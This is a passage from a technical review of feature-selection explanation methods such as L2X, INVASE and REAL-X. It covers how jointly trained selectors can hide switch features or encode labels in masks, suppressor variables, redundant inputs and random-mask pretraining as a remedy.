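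They give a medical example of what such an omission would hide. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal troponin result means doctors should judge the severity from images of the heart, while a normal result suggests the pain has another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained method that explains predictions of death could highlight the heart images for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever highlighting troponin. Those explanations would not show a doctor that the blood test decided which images mattered.

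To test whether this happens in training, Jethani and colleagues used three synthetic tasks with eleven independent, normally distributed inputs. In each task, the sign of $x_{11}$ determines which of two formulas gives the label. The tasks draw on three formulas in total, one using two inputs and the others using four each, with no input in common. Because $x_{11}$ matters in every example, a perfect explainer would select it 100% of the time, but the lemma predicts a selection rate of 0% at the optimum.

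| Inputs used in the two cases, besides the switch | L2X selected the switch | INVASE selected the switch |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$–$x_2$ or $x_3$–$x_6$ | 24.3% | 41.1% |
| $x_1$–$x_2$ or $x_7$–$x_{10}$ | 31.2% | 47.2% |
| $x_3$–$x_6$ or $x_7$–$x_{10}$ | 61.5% | 37.6% |

Both methods often left out the switch, though less consistently than the lemma predicts. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's inconsistency to incomplete optimisation. L2X has no penalty on the number of inputs, so it gains nothing by leaving out the switch when there is room for it. This may explain its higher figure on the third task, where it could select five inputs, enough for the switch and the four others. On the first two tasks it could select only four, and in one of the cases the other inputs needed all four places.

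INVASE lost almost no accuracy through these omissions. It predicted 71.3%, 71.4% and 80.6% of labels correctly on the three tasks. REAL-X, a method with a separately trained predictor, selected the switch every time and reached 70.1%, 71.5% and 79.6%.

### A removed input as a signal

The lemma about switch features requires each case to have its own set of inputs. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) showed that a switch can disappear from the explanation even without that condition. Many methods replace a removed input with zero, and that zero can come to represent one of the cases.

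Their example is a café whose profit depends on the temperature and on sales of drinks. Below 20°C, the drinks that matter are coffee and hot chocolate, and at 20°C or above they are coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature is important every day because it determines which drinks affect profit. Suppose the selector removes the temperature on warm days, and the predictor learns that a temperature of zero means warm weather. On a day at 27°C, the explanation contains three drinks and no temperature, and the prediction is as good as before. On a day at 8°C, the explanation still includes the temperature. Someone comparing the two explanations would wrongly conclude that temperature matters only in cold weather.

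In this café, the lists of drinks already reveal the weather, so the code that Jethani and colleagues described could remove the temperature on all days. But if profit depends on coffee and tea all year, with margins that differ between warm and cold weather, the lists are identical and reveal nothing, while a zero in place of the temperature still works as a signal. Ellinson and colleagues also cover switches that affect the outcome directly, as when a shop sells ice cream only at 25°C or above. Their result holds for any number of classes and for numerical predictions as well as labels.

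The theorem assumes that the switch's value affects the outcome only by determining which case applies. The proof starts with the intended solution, which selects the switch in every example. It then changes the selector to omit the switch in one chosen case, and changes the predictor to treat a missing switch as a sign of that case. Predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls by one input whenever that case occurs, so the altered selector and predictor have a lower loss than the intended ones.

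Any case can play this role, including the most common one. If $A_1,\dots,A_N$ are the possible cases for the switch $X_i$, it follows that

$$\text{achievable rate of missing the switch}\ \ge\ \max_k P(X_i\in A_k)$$

If 70% of days are warm, some solution leaves out the temperature on 70% of days and still has a lower loss than the honest solution. With two cases, the bound is always at least 50%.

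The code depends on the predictor being able to recognise a removed input. Ellinson and colleagues note that any fixed number can replace a continuous input, because the chance that a real value equals it exactly is zero. Zero works less well as the replacement when it is a common real value, as it is for background pixels or the number of iced teas sold in January. If a thermometer rounds to whole degrees, a reading of zero on a freezing day would look like a removed input, and so like a warm day.

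### How well the measurements fit

Ellinson and colleagues repeated the three synthetic tasks 20 times each, with their own settings. Since $x_{11}$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the bound is 50%. INVASE correctly selected the switch at a median rate of about 51%, and L2X at about 58%. Ellinson and colleagues take the closeness of these rates to the bound as support for their analysis.

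The claim is well supported for INVASE. It found 90%, 83% and 90% of the important inputs on the three tasks, and Ellinson and colleagues calculated that correcting the switch alone would raise all three figures above 99%. A case has either three or five important inputs, counting the switch. If INVASE always missed the switch in a three-input case and never in the other, it would lose a third of the important inputs in half of the examples and find 83% overall. If it missed the switch only in a five-input case, and always did so there, it would find 90%. Missing the switch at random half of the time would give 87% on the first two tasks. The reported 90% and 83% fit random omissions much less well than they fit a code in which a missing switch marks one case.

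The L2X figure is weak evidence. In the same experiments, L2X found only 44%, 53% and 53% of the important inputs, and choosing five of the eleven inputs at random would have found 45%. It did badly on all of the inputs, though slightly better on the switch than on the rest. With a million training examples instead of 10,000, it found between 83% and 91%. The earlier results from Jethani and colleagues are stronger evidence about L2X, because there it found about 80% of the important inputs on each task, yet selected the switch in only 24% and 31% of examples on the first two.

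Individual runs can also differ greatly from the medians. When Ellinson and colleagues varied the correlation between inputs and trained INVASE once per task at each level, the average rate of selecting the switch ranged from 5.9% to 84.4%. The lowest rate, at a correlation of only 0.1, is close to the complete omission that Jethani and colleagues predicted.

### From a possible code to a learned one

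These proofs all concern the lowest loss that any selector and predictor could reach together. They assume networks flexible enough to represent the code, masks that the predictor can recognise, and a penalty that favours shorter selections. They compare expected losses over the whole data distribution, so they don't address how a network would learn the code from a limited sample. Ellinson and colleagues state that theirs is an existence result. Training may settle in a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss, before it finds the code. It may also find a different code that misses the switch at a higher rate than the bound.

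The synthetic tasks offer a likely example of a local minimum. The two cases use entirely different inputs, so removing the switch in both would reduce the penalty more than removing it in one. INVASE usually removed it in only one, possibly because its predictor had already learned to treat a missing switch as a sign of, say, the positive case. If the selector then began to remove the switch in negative cases too, the predictor would at first apply the wrong formula to them, and the loss would rise before it could fall.

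INVASE also did not find a code that uses far fewer inputs. With eleven inputs, there are twelve masks that highlight at most one, so the choice of mask could signal the probability of the label at one of twelve levels. Rounding the probability this coarsely would increase the prediction loss only slightly, and the explanation would shrink from several inputs to at most one. This would probably have scored better on the training objective than the solution INVASE reached, which still selected nearly all of the inputs that mattered, apart from the switch.

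## What happens when the inputs repeat or depend on one another?

A combinatorial shortcut requires a dependence between the mask and the label. Dependence among the inputs is a separate and very common problem. Reviewers repeat themselves, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same brightness, and many medical measurements rise and fall together. Such dependence can make importance scores misleading even when the predictor uses only the content of the highlighted inputs, and it can also make a shortcut easier to learn.

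### Identical words

Take the review "dull, dull film", and suppose that a model gives each "dull" the value −2 and "film" the value 0.5. If the two copies of "dull" have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, together they add

$$-2w_1-2w_2=-2(w_1+w_2)$$

to the output, so only the sum of their weights matters. With a total of 0.8 on the two copies and 0.2 on "film", the output is −1.5 however the model divides the 0.8. The prediction loss is the same for every split, and training has no reason to prefer one.

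The table compares three splits. It also shows what happens if we delete one word at a time. To delete a word, we set its weight to zero and rescale the others to sum to 1. A negative output means a negative review.

| Weights on "dull", "dull", "film" | Output | Without first "dull" | Without second "dull" | Without "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | −1.50 | −1.17 | −1.17 | −2.00 |
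| 0.79, 0.01, 0.20 | −1.50 | 0.38 | −1.49 | −2.00 |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | −1.50 | −1.44 | −0.33 | −2.00 |

The rankings differ although the predictions are identical. Under both uneven splits, "film" ranks above one copy of "dull", even though "film" pulls the output towards positive. The results of the deletion test also depend on the split. With an even split, no single deletion changes the class, and deleting "film" moves the output further than deleting either "dull". Someone who tests one word at a time could conclude that "dull" hardly matters, but deleting both copies leaves an output of 0.5 and turns the review positive. With the split of 0.79 and 0.01, deleting only the first "dull" turns the review positive.

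Softmax attention gives equal weights to words with identical keys, so copies of a word with the same value can get different weights only if their keys differ. Positional encoding can cause this if it affects the keys more than the values. Near-synonyms such as "dull" and "boring" are a similar case, but their values differ slightly, so training favors one over the other only weakly.

This kind of repetition may partly explain why the predicted class usually stayed the same when Serrano and Smith deleted the vector with the highest weight. They suggest that the evidence is often spread across a document. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. They still found the result surprising, because their hierarchical models usually weighed ten or fewer sentences. Deleting groups of inputs would avoid the problem, but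 the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they could not search for the smallest group that changes each decision.

### An input that only cancels noise

Each copy of "dull" is evidence about the label. A suppressor variable is no evidence by itself, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI stands for explainable AI), begin with a label $z$ that is either 1 or −1. One input measures the label plus some noise $\eta$, and the other measures only the noise:

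$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_1-x_2=z$$

The best predictor of the label is $x_1 - x_2$, so if $x_1$ is 4 and $x_2$ is 5, the label must be −1. Someone who has only $x_2$ can only guess the label. But the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −1, so anyone who treats the size of a weight as importance will rank the two inputs equally.

In practice, the noise in two inputs is rarely identical. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues therefore also solve the case where the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier then weights the inputs in the ratio

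$$w_1:w_2=1:-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in their illustrations, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the weights is 1 to −1.01. The input that is unrelated to the label therefore gets the weight with the larger magnitude. Adding that input raises the best classifier's accuracy from 86.8% with $x_1$ alone to 96.9%.

They also derive formulas for two common tests of importance. Pixel flipping removes an input, which they model by setting its weight to zero, and permutation importance shuffles an input's values across the examples. Both measure how much the squared error rises. In the example above, pixel flipping gives 1.02 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, and permutation importance gives 1.91 and 0.51. Both tests rank the informative input first, but neither gives the suppressor a score of zero. The linear activation pattern, which Haufe and others introduced in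 2014, gives the suppressor zero because it scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, and the covariance of $x_2$ with the output of the best classifier is exactly zero.

An earlier experiment shows how much this matters when there are more inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) used artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The pattern that distinguished the two classes occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, occupied the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper-right corner could therefore help a classifier only by letting it remove interference from the signal elsewhere.

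They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. They scored each explanation method on how well it ranked the pixels associated with the class above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around one example, levelled off at about 0.6, as did two permutation methods. SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, did moderately well. The activation pattern and three related methods came close to 1. Some methods, including the permutation ones, gave the upper-right corner more importance than the lower-left corner, which contained the signal without the distractor.

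The activation pattern did well partly because of how the methods were scored. Wilming, Budding and colleagues count a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the class, and the activation pattern measures association with the output of a classifier that is nearly always right. LIME is meant to describe the classifier, and it may do that well despite its low score, but someone who uses a LIME map to find the signal will often look in the wrong corner.

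### An error or a fact about the model?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard a high score for a suppressor as a failure for most purposes people have in mind, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or discovering the causes of a disease. They argue that a non-zero score should always imply a statistical association between the input and the label. They also point out that deletion tests can't detect this failure, because removing a suppressor does make the predictions worse, so a method that highlights it appears faithful.

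Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level, so it may give sex a high importance score. A clinician who sees that score may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, while an auditor may suspect discrimination and have sex removed as an input. The model would then have only the raw marker level, which depends on sex, so its predictions could depend on the patient's sex more than before.

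The score is correct about the model's formula, since changing the recorded sex while holding the marker fixed changes the output, but it is wrong as a claim about the disease. Whether the model "uses" the suppressor is harder to settle. In the exact case above, the output $x_1-x_2$ always equals the label, so it is independent of $x_2$ across the data. If the noise rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The output depends on $x_2$ only if someone changes $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone. It seems best to keep the score but read it only as a sign that the model needs this input to interpret another one.

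The rule that Haufe and colleagues propose would reject some useful inputs along with the suppressors, because it is based on each input's own association with the label. If a label is positive exactly when two random yes-or-no inputs differ, each input by itself is independent of the label, but together they determine it completely. A switch feature can also matter only in combination with other inputs.

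Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that inputs need to be considered together and try to remove the false associations with causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes. For a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, but only 3% if the patient ate 60, because the larger breakfast already explains most of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values computed from such data therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, as if eating it protected the patient.

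Martin and Haufe's version sets the other inputs from outside instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose value by hand, it no longer contains any information about breakfast or diabetes, and the score for carbohydrate falls to zero. The calculation requires a correct diagram of what causes what, which observational data generally can't supply. The zero also describes diabetes, not the classifier, since an accurate classifier for this blood test still has to take breakfast into account.

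*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, a method that does not need a causal diagram. PatternLocal starts with a simple linear model fitted around one example, such as the one LIME produces. It then gives high scores to inputs that vary with the linear model's output among similar training examples. In a small test with two informative inputs and one that contained only noise, LIME gave the noise input substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

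Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on images of Tetris-like shapes in noise. It located the shapes better than LIME and the gradient-based methods. But when the noise was correlated and the shapes could move and rotate, two plain edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better. An edge detector never examines the classifier, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a method explains a classifier. The researchers also tuned every method's settings against the known correct answers, which nobody has for real images. They note that PatternLocal needs representative training data near each example and may fail when images are not aligned.

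### Words that the encoder has already mixed

In the "dull, dull film" example, each value belonged to one word. Once an encoder has combined the words, the weight at a position applies to a mixture of words rather than to the word at that position alone. How many words are mixed depends on the encoder. Serrano and Smith's convolutional encoder builds each vector from a word and up to two neighbours on each side. Their recurrent encoder runs over the whole sequence in both directions, so any vector can contain information from any word. In a transformer, each layer after the first combines vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

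A made-up example shows how quickly this could mix the words together. Suppose a text has ten words, and each layer keeps 60% of a position's own vector and takes the other 40% in equal parts from the other nine positions. After two layers, a word makes up 38% of the vector at its own position. After six layers it makes up 13%, barely more than the 10% that complete mixing would give. If attention then puts all its weight on the position of "dull", about 87% of the vector it passes on comes from other words. Real layers don't take simple averages, and a trained network may keep much more of each word.

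The experimental evidence on mixing is indirect. Two studies, one by Jain and Wallace and one by Serrano and Smith, found that attention compared better with gradients when no encoder had mixed the words, but neither measured what share of a vector comes from other words. A model with a different encoder may also learn a different way to classify the text, so mixing may not explain the whole difference.

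Mixing can also create redundancy that was not in the text. If "dull" occurs once but the encoder spreads its sentiment to nearby positions, attention can weight any of those positions and produce nearly the same output. This may be how Jain and Wallace could move attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

Heavy weight on a meaningless token may therefore be a code, or the encoder may have stored useful content at that position. Bai and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their default-token experiment because attention there weighted fixed word vectors that no encoder had mixed.

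### When several selections suffice

Methods such as L2X try to find a short selection of inputs from which a predictor can reach the same answer. Camburu defines the target as a minimal sufficient subset. The model makes the same prediction given only these inputs, and no smaller part of the subset would be enough, but other subsets may work equally well, and some may be shorter.

One of Camburu's invented models rates only the taste of a beer, using the strongest opinion about it. For the review "Tastes good, refreshing", the output is 0.6, because "good" and "refreshing" are both worth 0.6. The words "Tastes" and "good" are enough to produce this output, and so are "Tastes" and "refreshing". L2X returns one selection, with no indication that another exists. The SIS method searches for several selections, but only ones that have no inputs in common. Both selections here contain "Tastes",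 so SIS finds only one of them.

With more repetition, the number of correct answers grows quickly. If a review contains ten equally positive words and any three of them are enough, there are 120 minimal selections, of which at most three can be disjoint. Two explanation methods could highlight entirely different words in this review and both be right. A word's absence from one selection would not show that it was irrelevant.

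Shapley values handle repetition differently. Another of Camburu's models outputs 0.7 if a review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the only minimal sufficient subset is "nice", while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". The Shapley values show that "good" could substitute for "nice", but not whether the model needed both words or just one. Camburu suggests that using both kinds of explanation may give a fuller picture than using either alone.

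A minimal selection can also leave out inputs that cancel each other. Suppose a model adds up the opinions in "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", with scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.6. The total is 1, the same as for "amazing appearance" alone. The explanation omits the smell and the taste, although the model counted both.

Whether a selection is sufficient also depends on what replaces the hidden inputs. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the beer model attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect, so the second "amazing" goes with the smell. If we hide every word except "Tastes" and the second "amazing", taste is the only aspect left, so the model attaches that "amazing" to it and gives the same answer. These two words therefore pass the sufficiency test, even though the model never combined them when it read the full review.

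Correlated pixels cause a similar difficulty. If we keep one pixel in every block of four, a predictor trained on such images can learn to infer the missing pixels, since neighbours are usually alike. But the black-box model receives a grid of isolated dots unlike anything in its training data, and it may fail completely. A selection can therefore be sufficient for a newly trained predictor but not for the model it is supposed to explain.

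### How dependent inputs help a shortcut

These problems can all arise without a code in the mask, but the same conditions can help a selector develop one. In the earlier example of a long text, 101 words each agree with the label 60% of the time, independently of one another once the label is fixed. Any two agree with each other in only 52% of texts, a correlation of 0.04, so someone who compared them in pairs would think them almost unrelated. A selector that reads all 101 can still identify the label in about 98% of texts. It can then signal the label through any input, including one with no useful content, as happened in Bai and colleagues' default-token experiment.

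The selector gains its advantage from many partly independent clues, so it has none when the inputs are exact copies. If the 101 words were all copies of one word, a selector that read them all would be right only 60% of the time. A code could then give the predictor no more information about the label than a single visible copy does.

A suppressor can give the selector a similar advantage. Suppose the mask may show only one of the two inputs in the example with a correlation of 0.8. A selector that always shows $x_1$ limits the predictor to 86.8% accuracy. A selector that reads both inputs, then shows $x_1$ when it predicts a positive label and $x_2$ when it predicts a negative one, lets the predictor reach 96.9%. Joint training would favour the second selector, which encodes its predicted label in its choice of input, and the mask would highlight $x_2$, which measures only noise, as the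 explanation for every negative prediction.

Redundancy also lets the selector send extra information without reducing the useful content that the predictor receives. If five words in a review would each justify the same prediction, the selector can highlight any one of them, and its choice can carry up to $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits. For example, the selector could highlight the earliest of five positive words when the rest of the review is also positive, and the latest when it is mixed. The predictor could then adjust its confidence, while a reader would see a sensible positive word highlighted every time.

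## Does training the predictor on random selections remove the shortcut?

The selector's choice among five equally good words can carry a code, but the code works only if the predictor learns what each choice means. Joint training makes the code easy to learn because the predictor sees each text only with masks that the selector assigned. Medical trials avoid a similar problem by assigning treatments at random, and Bai and colleagues proposed assigning masks at random too.

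### Random attention pretraining

Their procedure trains the predictor first and the selector afterwards:

1. For each training example, draw a mask at random, without using the input or the label.
2. Train the predictor to predict the label from the masked input.
3. Freeze the predictor, so that its parameters no longer change.
4. Replace the random masks with a trainable selector, and train only the selector to lower the frozen predictor's loss.

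In the five-word example, random masks show the neutral first word in positive texts as often as in negative ones. The predictor therefore learns that a text has a 50% chance of being positive when only its first word is visible, and an 80% chance when a positive middle word is visible.

If the selector uses the first and last words as a code for the majority, the frozen predictor outputs 50% every time. Its log loss is then 0.693, the same as with no text. Highlighting a middle word on the majority's side lowers the average loss to 0.367, so training pushes the selector towards the informative words.

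Freezing the predictor also prevents a code from developing from a chance correlation. If an untrained selector happens to highlight the first word slightly more often in positive texts, the predictor can't learn from the coincidence. Subtler codes fail for the same reason. The selector could use the position of a positive word to signal whether all three middle words agree, but the frozen predictor would output 80% wherever the word appeared.

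Random masks also remove the reward for using a missing switch feature as a signal. In the café example, suppose that 70% of days are warm and that a pattern of drink sales means a 90% chance of a profit on warm days but 20% on cold days. Random masks hide the temperature on both warm and cold days during training. If the pattern is equally common on both, the predictor learns to predict a 69% chance of a profit whenever the pattern appears without a temperature. Hiding the temperature then raises the expected loss by 0.51 on cold days and by 0.13 on warm days.

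The selector should still omit the temperature on warm days if the penalty for each selected input is above 0.13. After random-mask training, omitting it increases the prediction loss, but a high enough penalty can outweigh that increase.

### How REAL-X trains its selector

REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2021, applies the same idea without requiring two separate stages. Its predictor learns from random masks $r$ that keep each input with probability one half:

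$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,r);\theta)\big]$$

Its selector gives each input its own probability of being kept and draws a selection $s$ from those probabilities. Training adjusts the selector's parameters $\beta$ to maximise the same objective as in joint training, which is the predictor's log-probability for the label minus a penalty for each selected input. Each batch updates both parts, but the predictor's update uses only the random masks, so the selector's choices never influence what the predictor learns. Jethani and colleagues also tried training the predictor to completion first, as in pretraining, and got about the same results.

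The selector's update is harder to compute because keeping or hiding an input is a yes-or-no choice. One way around this is to draw a selection, see how well the predictor does with it, and make successful selections more likely. This gives the right direction on average, but single draws are very noisy. REAL-X reduces the noise with a technique called REBAR. If $h$ is the predictor's log-probability for the correct label, the estimated gradient is

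$$\big[h(s)-h(\tilde z)\big]\nabla_\beta\log q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x)-\nabla_\beta h(\tilde z)+\nabla_\beta h(z)$$

$z$ is a smooth version of the selection, and REBAR rounds each of its entries to 0 or 1 to get $s$. $\tilde z$ is a second smooth version, drawn so that it rounds to the same $s$. Subtracting $h(\tilde z)$ removes much of the random variation from using a single draw, because $h(\tilde z)$ tends to be high when $h(s)$ is high. The last two terms correct for the subtraction, so the estimate stays correct on average. The penalty doesn't need such an estimate, because the expected number of selected inputs is the sum of the selector's probabilities.

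### What REAL-X selected

BASE-X is the most useful comparison because it uses the same gradients and the same kind of penalty as REAL-X but trains its predictor jointly. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for the three synthetic tasks with a switch feature, in order from task one to task three. The last column is the false discovery rate, the share of selected inputs that did not matter.

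| Method | Switch selected | Important inputs found | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100, 100, 100 | 98.4, 96.7, 93.5 | 10.7, 6.3, 2.6 |
| BASE-X | 35.0, 24.5, 27.2 | 84.7, 75.6, 83.5 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.1 |
| INVASE | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | 80.6, 80.4, 86.3 | 1.3, 3.1, 1.1 |
| L2X | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | 78.5, 81.1, 81.0 | 22.0, 20.2, 19.0 |

REAL-X selected the switch in every example and selected the largest share of the important inputs on each task. It also selected more irrelevant inputs than BASE-X and INVASE did. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to its predictor having to work with random selections. The size of the penalty may also be a cause, since a lower penalty does less to discourage selecting useless inputs. The team chose each method's penalty for the best accuracy, which gave REAL-X 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1 on the three tasks, and gave INVASE and BASE-X values between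 0.125 and 0.2.

When Ellinson and colleagues repeated the three tasks, REAL-X again selected the switch every time. Its median false discovery rates were 15%, 9% and 4%, compared with 4%, 1% and 9% for INVASE. REAL-X also had a rate of 9% on a simpler task with two important inputs and no switch, where INVASE made no false discoveries. So REAL-X's false discoveries are not just a side effect of handling switches.

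On MNIST digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor. The independent evaluator, EVAL-X, correctly classified 86.7% of the digits from the same pixels, compared with 56.9% for the best jointly trained method. The pixels REAL-X selected followed the strokes of the digit or covered regions that distinguish one digit from another.

The evaluation model is trained on the same kind of random masks as REAL-X's predictor, so the test favours REAL-X over the other methods. This can't explain most of the difference, because a model shouldn't need training on random masks to recognise a digit from informative pixels.

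Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Doctors can diagnose it by comparing the heart's width with the chest's, so a good selection should show the edges of both. For 50 randomly chosen test images, two radiologists saw each method's selection in random order and ranked the selections by whether they contained enough information for the diagnosis, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

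An average of 1.08 means the radiologists put REAL-X first, alone or tied, almost every time. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X is good evidence that the change in predictor training made the selections more useful to an expert. But the radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, so their rankings don't establish that a classifier reading the whole image relied on those regions.

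### The cost of learning every mask

With $D$ inputs, the predictor has to give the right probabilities for all $2^D$ possible hard masks. Eleven inputs allow 2,048 masks, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST image allow about $10^{236}$. Bai and colleagues point out that pretraining gives equal weight to all masks, although most are useless as explanations. They expect this to be most problematic when there are many inputs or when inputs matter mainly in combination.

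Jethani and colleagues measured the loss from using a single network on the synthetic tasks, which had few enough masks to train a separate network for each. They scored REAL-X's selections by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. EVAL-X, the single network, scored 0.774, 0.804 and 0.873 on the three tasks, and the 2,048 separate networks scored 0.798, 0.807 and 0.876. The loss is small here, but nobody can repeat the comparison with hundreds of inputs.

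The random masks also leave much more of the input visible than most explanations do. If each pixel is visible with probability one-half, nearly every mask of an MNIST image shows between 350 and 434 pixels. For a 400-word review, the chance that a random mask shows exactly ten words is about 1 in $10^{101}$. A predictor trained this way will never receive a ten-word selection before the selector starts to produce them, so its outputs for such selections are extrapolations.

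Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor would be correct for every mask, because every mask has some chance of appearing in training. But this is little help if masks that select only ten words never appear in practice. Drawing masks of that size would remove the mismatch in size, but there would still be far too many ten-word selections to cover in training.

A predictor may learn to handle sparse random masks more easily for text than for images. Bai and colleagues note that people can often guess a sentence's sentiment from a few random words, while a few random pixels reveal little about a picture. This fits their finding that pretraining helped on film reviews but did badly on handwritten digits. They also found that pretraining worked better with more powerful predictors. They advise caution with layers that behave differently in training than in use, such as dropout,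 because the method needs well-calibrated probabilities.

An undertrained predictor gives the selector bad guidance. Suppose that training on the five-word texts ends too early, so a visible positive middle word raises the predictor's output only to 52% and a negative one lowers it only to 48%. Suppose also that, by chance, the predictor outputs 55% when only the first word is visible and 45% when only the last is. Highlighting a middle word on the majority's side then gives an average loss of 0.662, while the code that uses the first and last words gives 0.619. The selector should therefore learn the code, even though the predictor is frozen.

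The result would be right for 89.6% of texts, because any answer above 50% counts as positive. Its confidence would never rise above 55%, so the problem would show up in the log loss but not in the accuracy. A similar leaning may explain why the default tokens kept some attention after Bai and colleagues applied pretraining, and why they kept more in negative reviews than in positive ones.

A separately trained evaluator would probably have different accidental biases, so this kind of code should fail with it. That may explain part of the drop from 93.8% to 86.7% on MNIST when EVAL-X replaced REAL-X's own predictor. REAL-X's selector learned from that predictor alone, and some of what it learned may have been specific to the predictor's errors.

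REAL-X also has trouble with correlated inputs. Ellinson and colleagues took real records of credit-card customers, including bills and payments from consecutive months, and generated labels from them with the same formulas as in the synthetic tasks, using age as the switch. REAL-X found 63%, 79% and 48% of the important inputs on the three switch tasks, compared with 58%, 80% and 73% for INVASE. On each task, more than a third of the inputs REAL-X selected were irrelevant.

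On a task without a switch, where four inputs mattered, REAL-X found only 49% of them, while INVASE found them all. Yet REAL-X predicted the labels slightly better (AUROC 0.878 against 0.863), so poor training of the predictor is unlikely to explain why it missed inputs. A predictor trained on random masks learns to use one month's bill when another is hidden, so the selector probably loses little by choosing the wrong month. These experiments come from a paper that introduces a rival method, Hide&Seek, but the comparison between REAL-X and INVASE doesn't depend on how well Hide&Seek works.

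### Evidence chosen to agree

Even a perfect predictor would leave a further problem, because the selector still reads the whole input before it chooses. In the five-word example, it can still highlight a middle word that agrees with the majority. The predictor receives one positive word and predicts "positive", as it should. That prediction is right 89.6% of the time because the selector has read the other two middle words, whereas the word alone would be right only 80% of the time.

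The effect is much larger when the evidence is spread thinly. In the example of 101 words that are each right 60% of the time, the majority of ten randomly chosen words would be right about 73% of the time, counting ties as half right, while a single word chosen from the majority's side would be right about 98% of the time. Random-mask training removes the arbitrary codes, but the selector still does most of the classification. Measuring accuracy with an independent judge wouldn't reveal this either, because a positive word also makes the judge more likely to predict a positive label.

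*Don't be fooled* examines when such a choice can mislead a reader. In one example, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but an explanation that leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain" might make the chance look like 80%. The paper proves that an explanation computed from the input alone can't, on average, predict the label better than the whole input. But an explanation chosen to support the predicted class can still exaggerate the probability of that class for particular inputs.

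REAL-X has some protection against exaggeration. Suppose two of the three middle words in a text are positive and one is negative, so the whole text implies an 80% chance of a positive label. Showing both positive words would imply 94%, while showing one would imply the correct 80%. A method that selects the strongest support for "positive" would show both. REAL-X should show one, because the overconfidence from showing both raises its expected training loss from 0.500 to 0.615. *Don't be fooled* calls REAL-X "distribution-aware" because it favors selections that imply probabilities close to those for the full input. Still, a reader who sees only one positive word won't learn that the text also contains a negative one.

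Researchers disagree about whether this counts as leakage. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid it, because its predictor never learns to interpret the selector's masks. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* concludes that REAL-X improves matters without solving the underlying problem. Its definition concerns anyone who knows how the selector behaves, whether or not the predictor can use that knowledge. There is no label leakage only if

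$$p(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose }S)$$

for every selection $S$ that the selector can make, where $x_S$ stands for the values of the selected inputs. In the five-word example, the left side is 80% for a positive middle word and the right side is 89.6%. The choice also reveals something about the hidden words. Given one positive middle word, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the other two is positive. Once we know that the selector always sides with the majority, it is certain.

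The paper proves that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the inputs it selects. The selector in the example does not meet this condition, however the predictor is trained, because changing the two hidden words from positive to negative would change which word it highlights.

### What the guarantee covers

Bai and colleagues write that with pretraining "the interpretability is guaranteed". They argue that the frozen predictor gives unbiased estimates, so training the selector against it finds the ideal mask. They later acknowledge that the predictor may fail to learn those estimates when the inputs are numerous or complicated. The guarantee also requires the selector to find the mask with the lowest loss, which training may not achieve.

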